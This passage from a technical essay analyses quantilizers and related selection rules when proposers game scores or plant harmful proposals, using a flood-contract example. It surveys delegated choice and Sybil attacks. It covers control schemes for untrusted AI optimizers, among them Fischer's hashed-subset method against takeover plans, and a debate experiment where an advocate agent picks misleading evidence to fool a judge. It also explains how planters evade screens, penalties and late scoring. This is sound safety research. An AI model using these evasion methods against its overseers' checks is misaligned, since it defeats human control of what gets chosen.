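2. Authors compete for the places until tuning costs a finalist as much as that expected prize.
3. There are qN finalists, so together they spend V on tuning, whatever q is.

The random draw therefore doesn't reduce the total resources proposers use for tuning, but spreads them over more proposals. Suppose the resources needed rise with the square of the amount of tuning. Each of the 50 finalists then tunes about one-seventh as much as the lone winner of a maximizer's contest would, since the square root of 50 is about 7, and the total amount of tuning is about seven times as large. If hidden harm is proportional to tuning, the chosen proposal does about one-seventh as much harm, although the pool as a whole contains more. Only the chosen proposal matters for safety, so the quantilizer helps in this case.

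Competitors who differ in ability or resources can respond less favourably. In *The Race for Elite Destinations*, Kim (2026) models South Korean families who pay for tutoring to get their children into sought-after careers, and fits the model to household data. About 18% of young people get such a career. Kim considers replacing the ranking by exam score with a qualified lottery, which allocates places at random among those who qualify through the exam.

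| Share who qualify | Spending on the contest, as a share of family income |
|---|---|
| 18% (no lottery) | 5.0% |
| 25% | 5.2% |
| 35% | 5.5% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 70% | 4.8% |
| 85% | 4.1% |
| 100% (pure lottery) | 0% |

A slightly wider draw increases spending, because families who previously had no realistic chance now compete to qualify. Spending falls below its original level only when well over half of young people qualify. Kim also reports an estimate by H. Kang that drawing lots among applicants above a cutoff for a tier of colleges would reduce spending on tutoring by only 7 to 11%.

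These percentages don't apply to the flood competition, which has fifty finalists for one contract, while even Kim's pure lottery has only five or six candidates per place. The mechanism could still apply, however. If a city raised q from 5% to 10%, each finalist's chance would halve, but authors who had been out of contention would have a reason to hire someone who knows how the scoring works.

Only q = 100% is certain to remove the incentive to game the score, because the score then has no effect on the choice. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom made a similar point about employment in 1991. If an employer can measure only some of an employee's tasks, rewarding those tasks draws effort away from the others, and a fixed wage can be better than any bonus. Setting q = 100% is like paying a fixed wage, but it gives up all the benefit of scoring.

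### Choosing from other people's proposals

Economists also study delegated choice, in which a selector depends on others to find its options. The principal, such as a regulator, can't search for plans. The agent, such as a company seeking a merger, can search but has its own preferences. The principal can only accept or reject what the agent proposes, and can't pay the agent for a better plan.

*Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2025) traces the version of delegated choice with a list of separate options to a 2010 paper by Mark Armstrong and John Vickers. In that model, the principal announces in advance which kinds of project are acceptable. The principal can check what the proposed project is worth to each side, but not which projects the agent left out.

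In *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018) study a model in which an agent examines n options and proposes one, and a principal accepts any proposal that reaches a minimum value the principal has set. They prove that, with the right minimum, the principal can expect at least half of what examining the same options directly and taking the best would yield. This holds however much the agent's preferences differ from the principal's, provided the agent prefers any accepted proposal to none.

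The theorem draws on the mathematics of deciding when to stop searching, where a standard argument shows where the half comes from. Suppose the options' values are independent and vary continuously, and set the minimum θ so that there is a 50% chance that at least one option reaches it.

1. Half the time, the agent has an acceptable option and proposes one. It is worth at least θ, which contributes at least θ/2 to the principal's expected value.
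2. Each option also has some average excess over θ, counting zero when it falls short. At least half the time, none of the other options is acceptable, so an agent with this acceptable option must propose it. The principal therefore gets at least half of all the average excesses added together.
3. The best option is worth, on average, no more than θ plus the sum of those excesses. The principal gets at least half of each part, and so at least half of the whole.

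The first step requires the principal to know that an accepted proposal is worth at least θ. With an imperfect score, the principal knows only that the proposal scores at least θ. The theorem then guarantees half of the best expected score, and we still have to subtract the hidden harm of whichever plan the agent prefers. If a firm has twenty flood plans that pass and one of them has the rigged pumps, it can propose that one.

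Competition can push agents to offer better plans. In *Delegating to Multiple Agents*, Hajiaghayi, Rezaei and Shin (2023) study a principal who receives proposals from several agents and takes the best. If the agents know one another's options, the agent with the best option must propose something worth at least as much to the principal as the runner-up's best, or the runner-up could win. This pressure can fail when agents know only the general range of their rivals' options. If the agents then differ in ability, or if their interests are correlated with the principal's, there are cases with an equilibrium in which they all propose their worst options for the principal.

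A quantilizer weakens this competitive pressure. The strongest firm has to beat only the fifty-first plan, not the second-best, so it can choose the plan it likes best among those that clear the cutoff. Firms also compete only on what the selector can see. Competition therefore gives them no reason to reduce hidden harm, and encourages it if it makes a high score easier to get.

*Simple Delegated Choice* (Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2024) examines what happens when the principal can't verify values. The principal decides beforehand which options to allow, and the agent picks one of them. In one example, each of 100 options has a 1% chance of being worth almost 1 and is otherwise worthless. The agent knows which are valuable but always prefers the highest-numbered option available. Whichever options the principal allows, they can expect only about 0.01, compared with about 0.63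 if they could see the values and choose directly.

Khodabakhsh and colleagues also show that if the options' values are independent, the principal can exclude the options that the agent is most biased towards and get at least a third of what the best possible list would achieve. But this requires the principal to know the agent's bias for or against each option. A city could use such a rule if it knew that contractors favour expensive plans, but not if it was unaware of a firm's interest in a particular plan.

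Paying to check proposals recovers some of the value lost to strategic proposals. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025) studies a model in which the agent may lie about a proposal's value and the principal can pay a fee to learn the true value of any option. If consulting the agent is free, the better of two simple policies achieves at least a third of what the best policy could achieve with the same fees. One policy inspects only the agent's proposal, and the other ignores the agent and takes the option with the highest expected value. The guarantee does not promise a third of what full knowledge would bring. It also assumes that an inspection always reveals the true value, which may not be the case for a clause in a maintenance annex that matters only years later.

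Proposers can also have more power when the selector's fallback is worse. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed this in 1978 for officials who can make voters a take-it-or-leave-it budget offer. Voters who would otherwise have no school budget will accept one much larger than they want. A quantilizer that must choose something from the pool has no fallback, even if every finalist is bad.

### When tuning makes proposals better

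Proposers who know how they are scored may write better proposals. If the score counts protected houses, some proposers will find a barrier that really does protect more houses. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, argue against treating all effort to raise a score as gaming, and work out when a scoring rule can encourage the useful kind.

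In their example, a student can study, cheat on a test, or copy homework answers. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to both the test score and the homework score, while an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test score alone and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework score alone. If only the test counts, cheating is the better use of an hour. If the two scores count equally, an hour of studying raises the final grade by 2 points and an hour of cheating or copying raises it by 1.5, so the student studies. Matching the gains from an hour of studying would take 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying.

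If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, 48 minutes split evenly between them would match an hour of study, and no weighting would make the student study. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, in their model, a weighted sum of the measured features is enough to encourage the desired effort if people can't match its results with less effort of other kinds. Otherwise, no rule that rewards higher values of those features will work.

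A better score could similarly discourage proposals for the barrier that leaves out the hospital. If the score counted hospital beds as well as houses, redrawing the barrier this way would gain points for houses but lose them for beds, while a better barrier could gain points for both. The quantilizer's random draw doesn't change how people try to raise their scores. A proposer who needs to reach a cutoff will use the easiest way to do so, whether the prize is a contract or a 2% chance of one.

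We can extend the flood model by assuming that some fraction of the 20 extra points reflects a real improvement in quality. If everyone tunes, the city benefits when that fraction is more than half, because the real gain then exceeds the 10 units of harm. If only 10% of authors tune, the fraction has to be above 89%, because the gain must also make up for the better untuned proposals that tuned ones displace. Tuning that would benefit the city if everyone did it can therefore harm the city when only a few authors do it.

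How much of the effort is useful will vary between competitions. Gross and Bergstrom assume in their main example that better ideas make up for a third of the effort researchers put into writing a proposal. Myers (2022), in *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests*, cites a survey in which US scientists estimated that about 38% of their proposal-writing time contributes directly to their scholarship. Myers regards this as a lower bound because scientists who dislike writing proposals have a reason to give a low figure.

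His own analysis covered 2,640 professors at US universities. After he adjusted for the funding they expected to win and many other differences, those who expected to spend more time raising funds did not expect to spend significantly less time on research. One explanation is that writing proposals improves ideas and so leads to more research. But the data are the professors' own forecasts, and better ideas might lead people to do more fundraising and more research. If the first explanation is right, a lottery that reduces the effort put into proposals also loses some of the science that effort would have produced.

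Designing a score that rewards the right effort is difficult even when the selector knows which effort it wants. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) shows that when features influence one another, finding a suitable scoring rule can be computationally hard, even if everyone knows the rule and how the features are connected. Kleinberg and Raghavan likewise assume that the evaluator knows how each kind of effort affects each feature. A city may be able to learn this about barriers and hospitals by studying how authors responded to earlier competitions. It can't do the same for a planted proposal whose harm affects none of the features in the score, because no choice of weights would make that harm lower the proposal's score.

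## Changes to the procedure that restore part of the guarantee

Even when the score can't reflect the harm in a planted proposal, the selector can change other parts of the procedure, such as who holds weight in the pool or when proposers learn the score. Several such changes give a better guarantee than ε/q, but each needs an extra assumption, and a proposer who knows about the change will try to make that assumption false.

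### One share of weight per person

The selector can stop the firm with the rigged pumps from crowding the finalists with copies of its plan by giving each person the same total weight, split among all the proposals that person submits. With n people, each holds 1/n of the base distribution. If m of them collude, their planted share is m/n, so their chance of winning is at most m/(qn). With 1,000 people and q = 5%, a firm that enters as one person has at most a 2% chance, however many versions it submits, and ten colluders have at most a 20% chance.

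The firm's obvious response is to enter under other people's names. With a $10 million contract at stake, a finalist's place is worth about $200,000, and many people would lend their names for less. If 1,000 honest people enter, the firm can take every finalist place with 53 borrowed or invented names.

Computer scientists call the use of multiple identities a Sybil attack. In *On Sybil-proof Mechanisms*, Pan, Mazorra and colleagues (2024) asked whether an organizer could set payments so that nobody gains from such an attack. In their model, several bidders compete for one prize, and each knows privately what it is worth to them. The organizer must always award the prize and treat bidders alike. No bidder may gain by misreporting a value or adding a second identity, whatever the others do. The only rule that meets these conditions is an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the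 second-highest bid. A lottery therefore fails at least one condition, whatever fees it charges. The auction would be a poor substitute for the lottery in the flood competition, because the firm that plans to hold the city to ransom may well value winning most.

Pan and colleagues also describe ways to avoid the result. One rule halves the chance that anyone wins each time a bidder is added. This makes extra identities unattractive, but with ten bidders the rule awards the prize less than once in 1,000 times. A more practical rule draws lots among bidders whose values exceed a threshold. It meets a weaker condition, under which using extra identities doesn't benefit a bidder on average as long as everyone else is honest and uses only one identity.

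Identity checks are the direct remedy, but they are not yet available to everyone. *TwoStepDemocracy* (2026), a thesis on decentralized voting, describes the European Union's digital identity wallet as still under development and limited to EU citizens. Systems that certify that an account belongs to a unique person, for example by having people attend an event, had not yet spread widely. Even a perfect check would keep out only invented people, so the firm could still ask its employees to enter.

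Another defence is to let people reject the winning proposal and keep the status quo. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) reports that this can work when up to a third of the voters are fake. Simple arithmetic gives the same figure. If a share s of the voters is fake, a change should need as many votes as all the fakes and half of the genuine voters have together, which is s + (1 − s)/2 of the total. Otherwise the fakes could impose a change that most genuine voters oppose. Genuine voters have 1 − s of the vote, so they can reach that threshold on their own only if s is at most one-third. But the vote protects the city only from harm that the voters can see.

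### Drawing the authors by lot

The selector could also pick authors at random from the whole population. The firm then couldn't add authors by recruiting volunteers, and its expected share of the authors would equal its share of the population.

In practice, organizers of citizens' assemblies first invite a large random sample and then draw the members from those who agree to take part (de Azevedo and Gölz, *Maximally Random Sortition*, 2026). Suppose 0.1% of a city's residents would plant a proposal for the firm. If everyone accepted the invitation, the planted share would be about 0.1% and the firm's chance of winning at most about 2%. If only 5% of ordinary residents accept but all of the firm's people do, the planted share rises to about 2% and the firm's chance to as much as 39%. Making service compulsory, as with juries, would bring both figures back down.

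Quotas give volunteers another way to manipulate the selection. Organizers want an assembly that matches the population in traits such as age and education, and some selection algorithms raise the chances of the volunteers who are least likely to be picked. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) points out that a volunteer who guesses which traits are scarce can falsely claim them and may raise their chance of selection to as much as 100%. An alternative is to keep the highest individual chance as low as possible, which resembles the quantilizer's cap on each proposal's probability.

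De Azevedo and Gölz instead choose at random among all the panels that meet the quotas, and prove that their method resists misreporting about as well as any method can when the pool is large. Their algorithm could make this random choice in 78 of 86 real selection problems. They also note that an unpredictable draw makes bribery harder. The firm can't know in advance whom to pay, but it can still approach the panel members once it learns their names, so the risk of bribery also depends on the time between the draw and the deadline.

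### Comparing with a trusted reference

The quantilizer's harm bound is relative to the distribution that limits its choices, which doesn't have to be the submitted pool. Let R be a trusted reference distribution, for instance the plans that the city's own engineers would write. The selector takes the highest-scoring submissions, but gives no proposal a probability above R(a)/q. The original proof then applies with R in place of γ:

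Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ R(a)c(a)

If a random draw from R has an expected harm of 0.2, the bound at q = 5% is 4 again, even if strategists wrote the entire pool.

The disadvantage is that this limits how often the selector can choose submitted proposals. If the submissions together hold only 2% of R's weight, their probabilities can add up to at most 40%, and the rest of the time the city must do something else, such as keep its present defences. An original plan that the engineers would almost never write has almost no chance of being chosen. The same is true of nearly any hundred-page document, because the engineers would almost never write that exact text.

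The selector would have to define R over kinds of plan instead of exact texts. The firm can then submit a plan of a common kind and put the harm in a detail that does not affect its category. If R gives 1% of its weight to barriers with ordinary pumps and the firm submits the only plan of that kind, its plan can have a 20% chance of being selected. The proof does not determine how fine the categories must be, but they have to separate harmful plans from harmless ones, which the score already fails to do.

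The selector also has to obtain R. An ordinary imitation of the engineers would give some weight to plans they would never write. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* offers a pessimistic alternative, an imitator that keeps every model of the trusted people that is still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability any of these models assigns to it. If the correct model is among them, no action gets more probability than the trusted people would give it. A quantilizer limited by these lower probabilities would therefore satisfy the bound for the real engineers too. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the remaining probability to ask for help, which it does less often as it learns. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator at a practical scale.

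A selector may have several reference distributions and not know which to trust. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) gives a method for this case that limits the risk of an output to R times the risk under the safe distributions, and abstains when the distributions do not overlap. A hostile distribution can then leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits beyond what the safe ones already reveal, or about 4.4 bits when R is 20.

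### A few trusted checks in a large untrusted pool

A selector may have only a little trusted material. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, study what can be learned when only a fraction α of the data is genuine and an adversary may have chosen the rest. If half or more is fake, the fake data can look just as genuine as the real data, so no method can be sure of the right answer. In many problems, however, an algorithm can produce a short list of answers that includes a nearly correct one. The selector can then use a small verified sample to pick out that answer, and the number of verified points it needs grows only logarithmically with the list's length.

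This works because an algorithm can separate out fake data that differs greatly from the genuine data, and fake data that resembles the genuine data can shift an estimate only slightly. A selector could use the method to estimate what honest flood plans typically look like and build a reference from that. But the limit on how far fake data can shift an estimate protects less when the aim is to choose one proposal. A planted plan that resembles the honest ones barely moves their average, but if the city builds it, the city suffers all of its harm.

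*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) studies a problem closer to the selector's. Many people rate many items, and most of the raters may be colluding adversaries who know how the honest ones behave. A manager also rates a small random set of the items. The aim is to select a given fraction of the items whose average quality is nearly as high as that of the true top fraction of the same size.

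The honest raters roughly agree, so their ratings form a large cluster. If they make up a fraction α of all raters, there can be at most 1/α separate clusters of that size, and the manager can compare each cluster with their own ratings and keep the closest match. Since each rater sees only a few items, the algorithm has to infer the clusters from all the ratings together. The manager's ratings are needed when honest raters are in the minority, because the adversaries could copy the honest pattern of ratings with the items shuffled.

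For a quantilizer, the result would replace ε/q with a limit that doesn't depend on the planted share. Suppose good proposals have a quality of 1 and planted ones 0, and at least 5% of the pool is good. If the method's tolerance is 5%, at most 5% of the finalists are planted, even if most of the pool is. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the manager needs 1/(q × tolerance²) ratings, which is 8,000 for a tolerance of 5% and 50,000 for 2%. With 1,000 flood plans, checking them all would be easier. But the number of ratings doesn't grow with the pool, so the method could be worthwhile for a platform with millions of submissions.

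The checks also work only if the manager and the honest raters can recognize a bad proposal. A firm that knows about the checks will therefore try to hide its proposal's harm from an honest expert reader, which is harder than hiding it from a formula.

### Answers from a random subset

In 2024, Simon Fischer proposed a way to get useful answers from a powerful but untrusted optimizer. The user wants any output that meets some target, but the optimizer might return one that also serves a dangerous purpose of its own. Fischer suggested accepting answers only from a randomly chosen subset of all possible outputs.

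The scheme uses a randomly chosen hash function, a rule that turns any text into a number, to sort the outputs into g groups. The optimizer knows the rule and has to find an acceptable output in one particular group. Suppose there are a trillion acceptable outputs, 1,000 of them dangerous, and g is ten million:

1. Each dangerous output has a 1-in-10-million chance of being in the group. The chance that the group contains any of them is at most 1,000 divided by ten million, or 0.01%.
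2. On average, the group contains 100,000 acceptable outputs. The chance that it contains none is at most ten million divided by a trillion, or 0.001%.

The optimizer will therefore almost certainly be able to find an acceptable answer but not a dangerous one. This requires g to be far larger than the number of outputs that are acceptable but dangerous, and far smaller than the number of all acceptable outputs. Fischer argues that the gap between these two numbers is probably wide, because a plan for taking over the world is extremely hard to devise, and one that also meets the user's target must be very rare.

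Written policies don't fit this description well. If a harmful flood plan has 50 places where either of two phrases would do, it has about 10^15 versions. The firm needs to try only about ten million of them to find one in the right group, and a computer can do that quickly.

Honest authors can reword their plans too, so the selector might multiply g by 10^15 to try to restore the balance. But an honest author with one good plan would then have only about a 1-in-10-million chance that any version of it was in the group. The scheme would still suit an optimizer that can search through vast numbers of plans that differ in more than wording, which a thousand human authors can't do.

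A standard form with no free text would remove most of the rewording, but it wouldn't stop the firm from attaching the maintenance annex to almost any good plan. There would then be about as many dangerous acceptable plans as harmless ones, and no value of g would separate them. The scheme is more plausible where harmful plans take extraordinary ingenuity to devise than where one added clause can make a good plan harmful.

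The selector also needs to draw the subset before the proposals are in, because drawing it afterwards only thins the pool at random. Keeping 100 of the 1,000 proposals leaves, on average, one of the ten planted ones. With five finalist places, that proposal again has a 20% chance of being chosen. Fischer also warns against enlarging the subset when no answer arrives, since the optimizer might be waiting for a subset that contains its target answer.

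### Throwing out the top scores

If planted proposals have suspiciously high scores, the selector could discard the top of the ranking. Suppose it discards the top 1% of the 1,000 proposals and draws from the next 5%. This would remove ten planted proposals if they had the ten highest scores. If nobody has planted anything, the selector loses the ten best honest proposals.

A firm that knows the rule will aim lower. If quality runs evenly from 0 to 100 and nobody else tunes their proposals, the selector draws from scores between about 94 and 99, so the firm aims for 96. Its ten proposals are then finalists again, with a combined 20% chance of selection. If the firm can't aim that precisely, it can enter ten decoys with enormous scores to fill the discarded places, and put the ten proposals it cares about just below them.

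Choosing the position of the cut at random after the deadline may add no protection. If the selector divides the top 20% into four equal bands, picks a band at random and draws a proposal from it, each proposal in the top 20% has the same chance of being selected as under an ordinary quantilizer with q = 20%.

Trimming makes more sense against accidental errors than against strategic proposals, because accidental errors may be concentrated at the very top of the ranking and don't move when the rule changes. Trimming doesn't change the formal guarantee, because the cap on each proposal's chance of being selected stays the same.

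### Announcing the score late

The selector can also collect the proposals before it reveals the scoring formula, so that nobody can tailor a proposal to it. If planted proposals then score no better than the rest of the pool, the chance that one of them wins is ε instead of ε/q. For ten planted proposals in a pool of 1,000, with q at 5%, that is 1% instead of 20%.

Announcing the score late helps only to the extent that proposers can't guess it. A firm can guess that any flood score will reward protected houses and low cost, and a planted plan that protects the city will do well under any sensible formula. Late announcement is therefore more useful against tuning than against planting. It also becomes less useful with each competition unless the selector changes the score.

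One way to keep the score uncertain is to publish several possible scores and pick one at random after the deadline. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) reports that when people game the system, the best random rule sometimes beats the best fixed rule and never does worse. Suppose there are ten possible scores, and the firm tunes its ten proposals to one of them. If the proposals get typical scores under the other nine, the overall chance that one of them is selected is about 2.9%. The firm would do better to tune them for all ten scores. If the scores measure very different things, that may be hard to do without improving the plan, but the firm could still keep the annex.

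### Keeping the score secret

Many organizations keep their decision rule secret. Researchers have studied this secrecy in strategic classification, where a decision-maker accepts or rejects people who can change how they appear, such as loan applicants who open extra credit cards.

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) compares a published rule with a secret one that people try to learn from the results of others. It mentions a German project that collected data from the public to reconstruct the secret formula of SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company. The paper's "price of opacity" is the increase in the decision-maker's error rate when people respond to their own estimate of the rule instead of the actual rule.

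Even a small error in people's estimate of a secret cutoff can matter, because they move to positions just inside where they believe it is. Many then end up on the wrong side, including some who deserved acceptance and would have adjusted correctly to a published rule. The decision-maker, who designed the rule for people who understand it, no longer knows how they will respond. Ghalme and colleagues find that secrecy can do a lot of harm, though in some cases it helps. In their loan data, secrecy particularly hurt applicants with few social connections, who had fewer results to learn from.

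*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies repeated decisions in which people know the past rules but not the current one, much as college applicants know last year's cutoff. People respond to a weighted average of the past rules. In the worst case, a decision-maker who hides the current rule makes many times as many mistakes as one who publishes it. The factor can be about 10 if people give each past rule 90% of the weight they give the one that followed it.

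Both results count wrong acceptances and wrong rejections equally, and much of the damage from secrecy comes from qualified people who guess wrong. A selector that cares mainly about avoiding one planted proposal might accept those losses. But it can't rely on secrecy to stop the firm, which can spend more than most residents on working out the rule. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a compromise in which the decision-maker releases enough information for qualified people to pass, but too little for others to game the rule. This works only if honest and dishonest proposers need different information, but the firm with the rigged pumps needs the same information as an honest engineer.

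### Lowering uncertain scores

The selector can lower the score of proposals it is unsure about, instead of hiding the score. Researchers have mostly studied this approach, called pessimism, for Best-of-N, in which a language model generates many answers to a question and returns the one with the highest score.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that Best-of-N can get worse as the number of answers grows, because a larger sample contains more answers that the score overrates. Their alternative sets a cutoff and gives each answer above it a probability proportional to its base weight times the amount by which its score exceeds the cutoff. This resembles a quantilizer, except that a quantilizer ignores differences in score above the cutoff. The method doesn't get worse as the number of answers grows, and its guarantee is the best possible up to a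 constant factor.

That guarantee limits how far the chosen answer can fall short of a good comparison rule. Up to a constant factor, the limit is √(C × E), where E is the average squared error of the score over the base distribution. C measures how strongly the comparison rule concentrates on a few answers, and is 20 for a rule that draws from the best 5%.

Planted proposals weaken this guarantee by raising E, the average squared error. Suppose values and scores range from 0 to 1, and honest proposals have an E of 0.0005, which gives a limit of 0.1. If 1% of the pool consists of planted proposals worth 0 but scored 1, E rises to about 0.0105 and the limit to about 0.46. An estimate of E from an earlier, honest pool wouldn't include this increase.

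The sloping top also rewards tuning more than a quantilizer does, because each extra point above the cutoff raises a proposal's chance of being chosen. If honest scores are spread evenly and ten of 1,000 proposals are planted with the maximum score, a sloping rule that keeps about the top 5% chooses a planted proposal about 33% of the time, compared with 20% for the quantilizer.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, subtract a separate penalty from each answer's score. They train a small network on typical answers to predict the internal features that the scoring model computes. An answer gets a larger penalty when the network predicts its features badly, because it is probably unlike the typical ones. They prove that the penalty improves on Best-of-N in a simplified setting where true quality is a linear function of an answer's features. The penalty also reduced the problem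 in their tests on language models.

The theorem assumes that the answers are independent samples from a model and that none were written to beat the penalty. A firm that knows about the penalty will make its plan look ordinary, with familiar wording and an annex in the usual format. The penalty may still stop the firm from exploiting bizarre errors in the score, but it will also lower the scores of honest authors with unusual ideas. Because the method of Yu and colleagues still takes the top result, one planted proposal that gets past the penalty can win every time. The selector can avoid this by ranking proposals by their penalized scores and then quantilizing, since the quantilizer's bound holds for any ranking.

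### Screening for harm

A selector that can find and remove the most harmful proposals lowers the maximum harm C in the bound. With ten planted and two accidentally harmful proposals, each with a harm of 100, the expected harm can reach 24. Suppose a screen reliably rejects any proposal with a harm above 20. It removes the two accidental proposals, and the firm can do the most harm by replacing its ten with versions whose harm is exactly 20. The expected harm is then at most about 4.

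This change improves the guarantee directly without requiring the selector to know who planted what, but it needs a screen that detects harm the score misses. If the screen misses each harmful proposal independently 10% of the time, about one of the ten planted proposals survives, leaving a 2% chance that a planted proposal wins. But the screen helps less than its error rate suggests if the firm may revise and resubmit, because the firm can keep trying until a version passes and then enter more plans with the same flaw. Limiting each person to one attempt and not explaining rejections would slow this down.

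Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suggested a related change in the discussion of Taylor's work. The quantilizer's bound holds for every possible harm function, including ones that single out an option for no discernible reason. Christiano proposed guarding only against harm functions that a learning system could efficiently learn. One could train two systems together, one to choose actions and the other to look for a harm function under which those actions are much worse than draws from the base distribution. In a variant, the second system bets on whether an action came from the first system or from the base distribution.

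The narrower guarantee leaves the selector freer to pursue a high score, because it may give a proposal more than 1/q times its base weight as long as the guarantee still holds for every learnable harm function. It also assumes that the real harm is learnable, which is reasonable for many accidents, since similar mistakes have happened before. But a planter will look for harm that the second system can't learn, such as harm from a clause that matters only when a particular supplier goes bankrupt. The comparison must also use a trusted reference rather than the submitted pool, where fifty copies of the clause would make it look normal.

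### Letting opponents divide and choose

Rivals may know about harms that the selector can't detect. *Adversarial Selection* (Cohen, Klement and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure that uses the knowledge of two parties with opposite preferences, such as the prosecution and defence in jury selection. Both parties know how the candidates rank from one side's favourite to the other's, but the organizer, who wants a small representative sample, doesn't. In this procedure, called the Quantile Mechanism, one party divides the candidates into groups and the other picks one from each.

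With 15 candidates and three places, the first party forms one group of three and two groups of five, and leaves two candidates out. Suppose it prefers high-ranked candidates and expects its opponent to pick the lowest-ranked member of each group. It then puts the candidates ranked 1st to 3rd in the small group, 4th to 8th in the second and 9th to 13th in the third. The opponent picks the candidates ranked 3rd, 8th and 13th, the middle candidates of the top, central and bottom five. The result is the same if the parties swap roles.

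Cohen and colleagues prove that no other sample of the same size matches the population better on three standard statistical measures than the one the procedure selects. The procedure does better than both random selection and letting each side strike out candidates. When there is only one place to fill, it selects the median candidate.

A representative sample of a pool that contains harmful proposals can include some of them. Suppose two firms rank 15 flood plans by safety, and the bottom three are harmful plans that were planted. The mechanism selects three plans, including the 13th, so one of the three is certain to be harmful, although only a fifth of the pool is. The severity of the harm doesn't affect the selection, because the procedure uses only the order of the candidates. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with numbers: the middle two of 1, 10, 12 and 100 are as representative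 as the middle two of 1, 2, 3 and 4.

The version with one place is more useful for safety. If the parties rank the plans by safety, the median plan is harmless as long as fewer than half are harmful. This is far better than a quantilizer at q = 5%, which guarantees nothing once 5% of the pool is planted. Adding bad plans moves the median only slowly. If planted plans make up the bottom 10% of the pool, the median falls at about the 44th percentile of the honest plans instead of the 50th.

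In return, the city gets a plan of median safety and does not use the score. The city also needs the firm to have a rival that knows about the rigged pumps and wants to keep them out. The firm can best respond by making a deal with its rival or choosing a harm that neither of them minds. For example, two contractors who both profit from expensive maintenance have no reason to rank a plan lower for what the city will pay to maintain it.

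## Experiments on selection under pressure from proposers

No published experiment appears to have run a quantilizer on a pool of proposals written by people trying to influence its choice. A direct test would reward authors whose proposals won, pay some of them extra for getting a concealed harm adopted, and count how often they succeeded at different values of q. Researchers have so far tested only parts of this: some ran quantilizers on human behaviour that nobody had planted or tuned, and others studied what happens when authors or AI models try to win over an imperfect judge, without a quantilizer.

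### Quantilizers trained on cooperative players

Carey's 2019 experiments used three simulated tasks. Each had a flawed score that was available to the algorithms and a hidden measure of true performance, so he could measure exactly how much the score missed.

| Task | Human recordings | Flawed score | What an agent that maximized the score did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish |
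| Hopper | 3,835 | How far the robot leans forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Points in the game | Trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely |

The quantilizers learned to imitate the top fraction q of the recordings, ranked by the flawed score, with q between 1% and 50%. They gamed the score less than the maximizers did. In Hopper, they clearly outperformed plain imitation only at q = 1%, and did about as well as imitation at larger values of q.

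This isn't the pattern the theory predicts. Video Pinball was the only one of the three tasks to meet the conditions for Taylor's guarantee, yet the quantilizers did best in Hopper. Carey points out that his quantilizers had only a sample of human behaviour to work from and learned an approximation of the finalists' behaviour. Sample size may also have mattered. At q = 1%, the Hopper quantilizer had about 38 recordings to imitate, while the Video Pinball quantilizer had about four.

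The people who made the recordings were trying to play well, and we can't assume the same of strategic proposers. If someone had added about 40 recordings of a robot toppling forward to the Hopper data, those recordings would probably have filled the top 1% of the ranking, and the quantilizer would have learned to fall over. Carey's results therefore show that quantilizing can limit the damage from a bad score when the pool is good, but they provide no evidence about a pool that contains planted proposals.

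### An advocate who picks the evidence

A 2026 experiment on AI debate comes closer to the strategic case because an agent chooses evidence to persuade a judge. It builds on a set-up that Irving, Christiano and Amodei used in 2018 as a small model of how people might supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

The judge is a small neural network that classifies an image after seeing only 4 of its 36 squares. When the squares are chosen at random, it recognizes handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset 61% of the time, compared with 99% for a network that sees the whole image. The agent sees the whole image, claims that the image belongs to some class, and shows the judge four squares to support the claim. It tries to make the judge confident in the claim, whether or not the claim is true.

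In consultancy, the agent works alone. In a debate, a second agent picks half of the squares and tries to lower the judge's confidence in the first agent's claim.

Quantilization sets how hard the agents optimize. For a lone advocate, it works as follows:

1. There are 58,905 ways to choose 4 squares out of 36. For each class, the advocate ranks them all by how confident they would make the judge in that class.
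2. It keeps the top k sets of squares for each class, and claims the class for which the judge's average confidence over those k sets is highest.
3. It shows the judge one of those k sets at random.

The evidence is random when k is 58,905, and the advocate is a maximizer when k is 1. The experimenters measured "selection accuracy", which is how often the advocate's claim was true. They used three collections of images, each in its original form and in a "whitened" form without the simple statistical differences between classes. In the following results, the judge is "frozen", which means it learned from random squares and doesn't adapt to the agents.

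| Images | Random evidence | Lone advocate, full optimization | Two-turn debate, full optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| MNIST, whitened | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.0% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.5% |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.3% |
| CIFAR10 (animals and vehicles) | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| CIFAR10, whitened | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

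As the lone advocate optimized harder, its accuracy fell by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points. With random evidence, the advocate claims whichever class the judge rates most likely on average over all 58,905 sets of four squares, so many of the judge's mistakes cancel out. With full optimization, a single misleading set can decide the claim. For example, if four squares of a "4" make the judge almost certain that the image is a "9", the advocate will claim a "9".

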